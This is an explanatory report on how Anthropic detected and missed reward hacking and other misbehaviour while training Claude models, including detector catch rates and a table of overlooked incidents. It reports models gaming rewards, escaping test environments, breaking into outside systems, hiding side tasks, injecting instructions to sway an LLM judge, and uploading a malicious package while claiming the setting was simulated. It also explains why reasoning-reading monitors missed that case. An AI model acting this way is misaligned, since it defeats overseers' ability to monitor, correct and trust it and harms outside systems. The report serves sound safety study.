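In February, Anthropic discarded three days of this model's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to a reviewer on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before this behaviour and changed the environments. Restoring an earlier version removes a learned exploit from the policy, which updating a detector cannot do.

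By spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, which it tries to avoid.

Some failures happened after detection, when human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives and so left flawed environments in training for longer. If a detector catches 90% of exploits and reviewers accept 70% of the correct flags, the whole process catches 63%. Improving the detector alone can raise this to at most 70%.

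Anthropic now tries to keep some detectors separate from training. After security incidents in July, it built a classifier that stops a model from breaking out of its test environment. Anthropic modified the version used in reinforcement learning so that training would not encourage the model to evade the classifier. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) says that Anthropic's alignment evaluations generally share no tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with training. These evaluations therefore serve as held-out detectors.

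The same system card describes an exploit that spread during training. Some computer-use environments rewarded the model for guessing login details, and related hacking then appeared in environments held out of training. Anthropic removed the affected environments from later runs.

Overall, the model successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. But in some tests it was better than earlier models at completing hidden side tasks without being noticed, and it had more control over its written reasoning than most of them. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The low rate could therefore mean that the model used fewer exploits, that the detector caught a smaller share of them, or both.

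### What developers missed

Known failures show how incomplete these records can be. In each case in the table, a developer or tester initially overlooked the misbehaviour. Not all of the cases are reward hacks in the narrow sense, and Anthropic rated the Fable 5.1 incident as low severity. The OpenAI case comes from Rogero, who cites a conference talk, and the others come from Anthropic's system cards and its September 2026 assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents.

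| What went unnoticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models exploited an internal system for over two months | The system crashed |
| A 24-hour test missed Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour | Anthropic monitored the model's later internal use |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 | Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR in August |
| Claude Fable 5 got out of a partner's test environment | The partner caught Fable 5.1 using the same exploit |

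Anthropic had already searched for incidents like the one in January, but its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, did not include the set containing that incident. A second scan covered about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. This result makes further cases less likely, but the scan would have missed any that the filter excluded or Claude did not recognise.

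A model can also respond to a detector within a single task. After an LLM judge rejected its work several times, an early version of Mythos Preview inserted instructions meant to sway the judge. Anthropic saw fewer than ten such cases and thought the attempt was unlikely to fool most models. A model can still try to get past a detector it encounters, even when the detector is kept out of the reward.

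Anthropic ran its newer detectors on the stored transcripts of the incidents. The detectors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but those that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and these detectors treated that claim as true.
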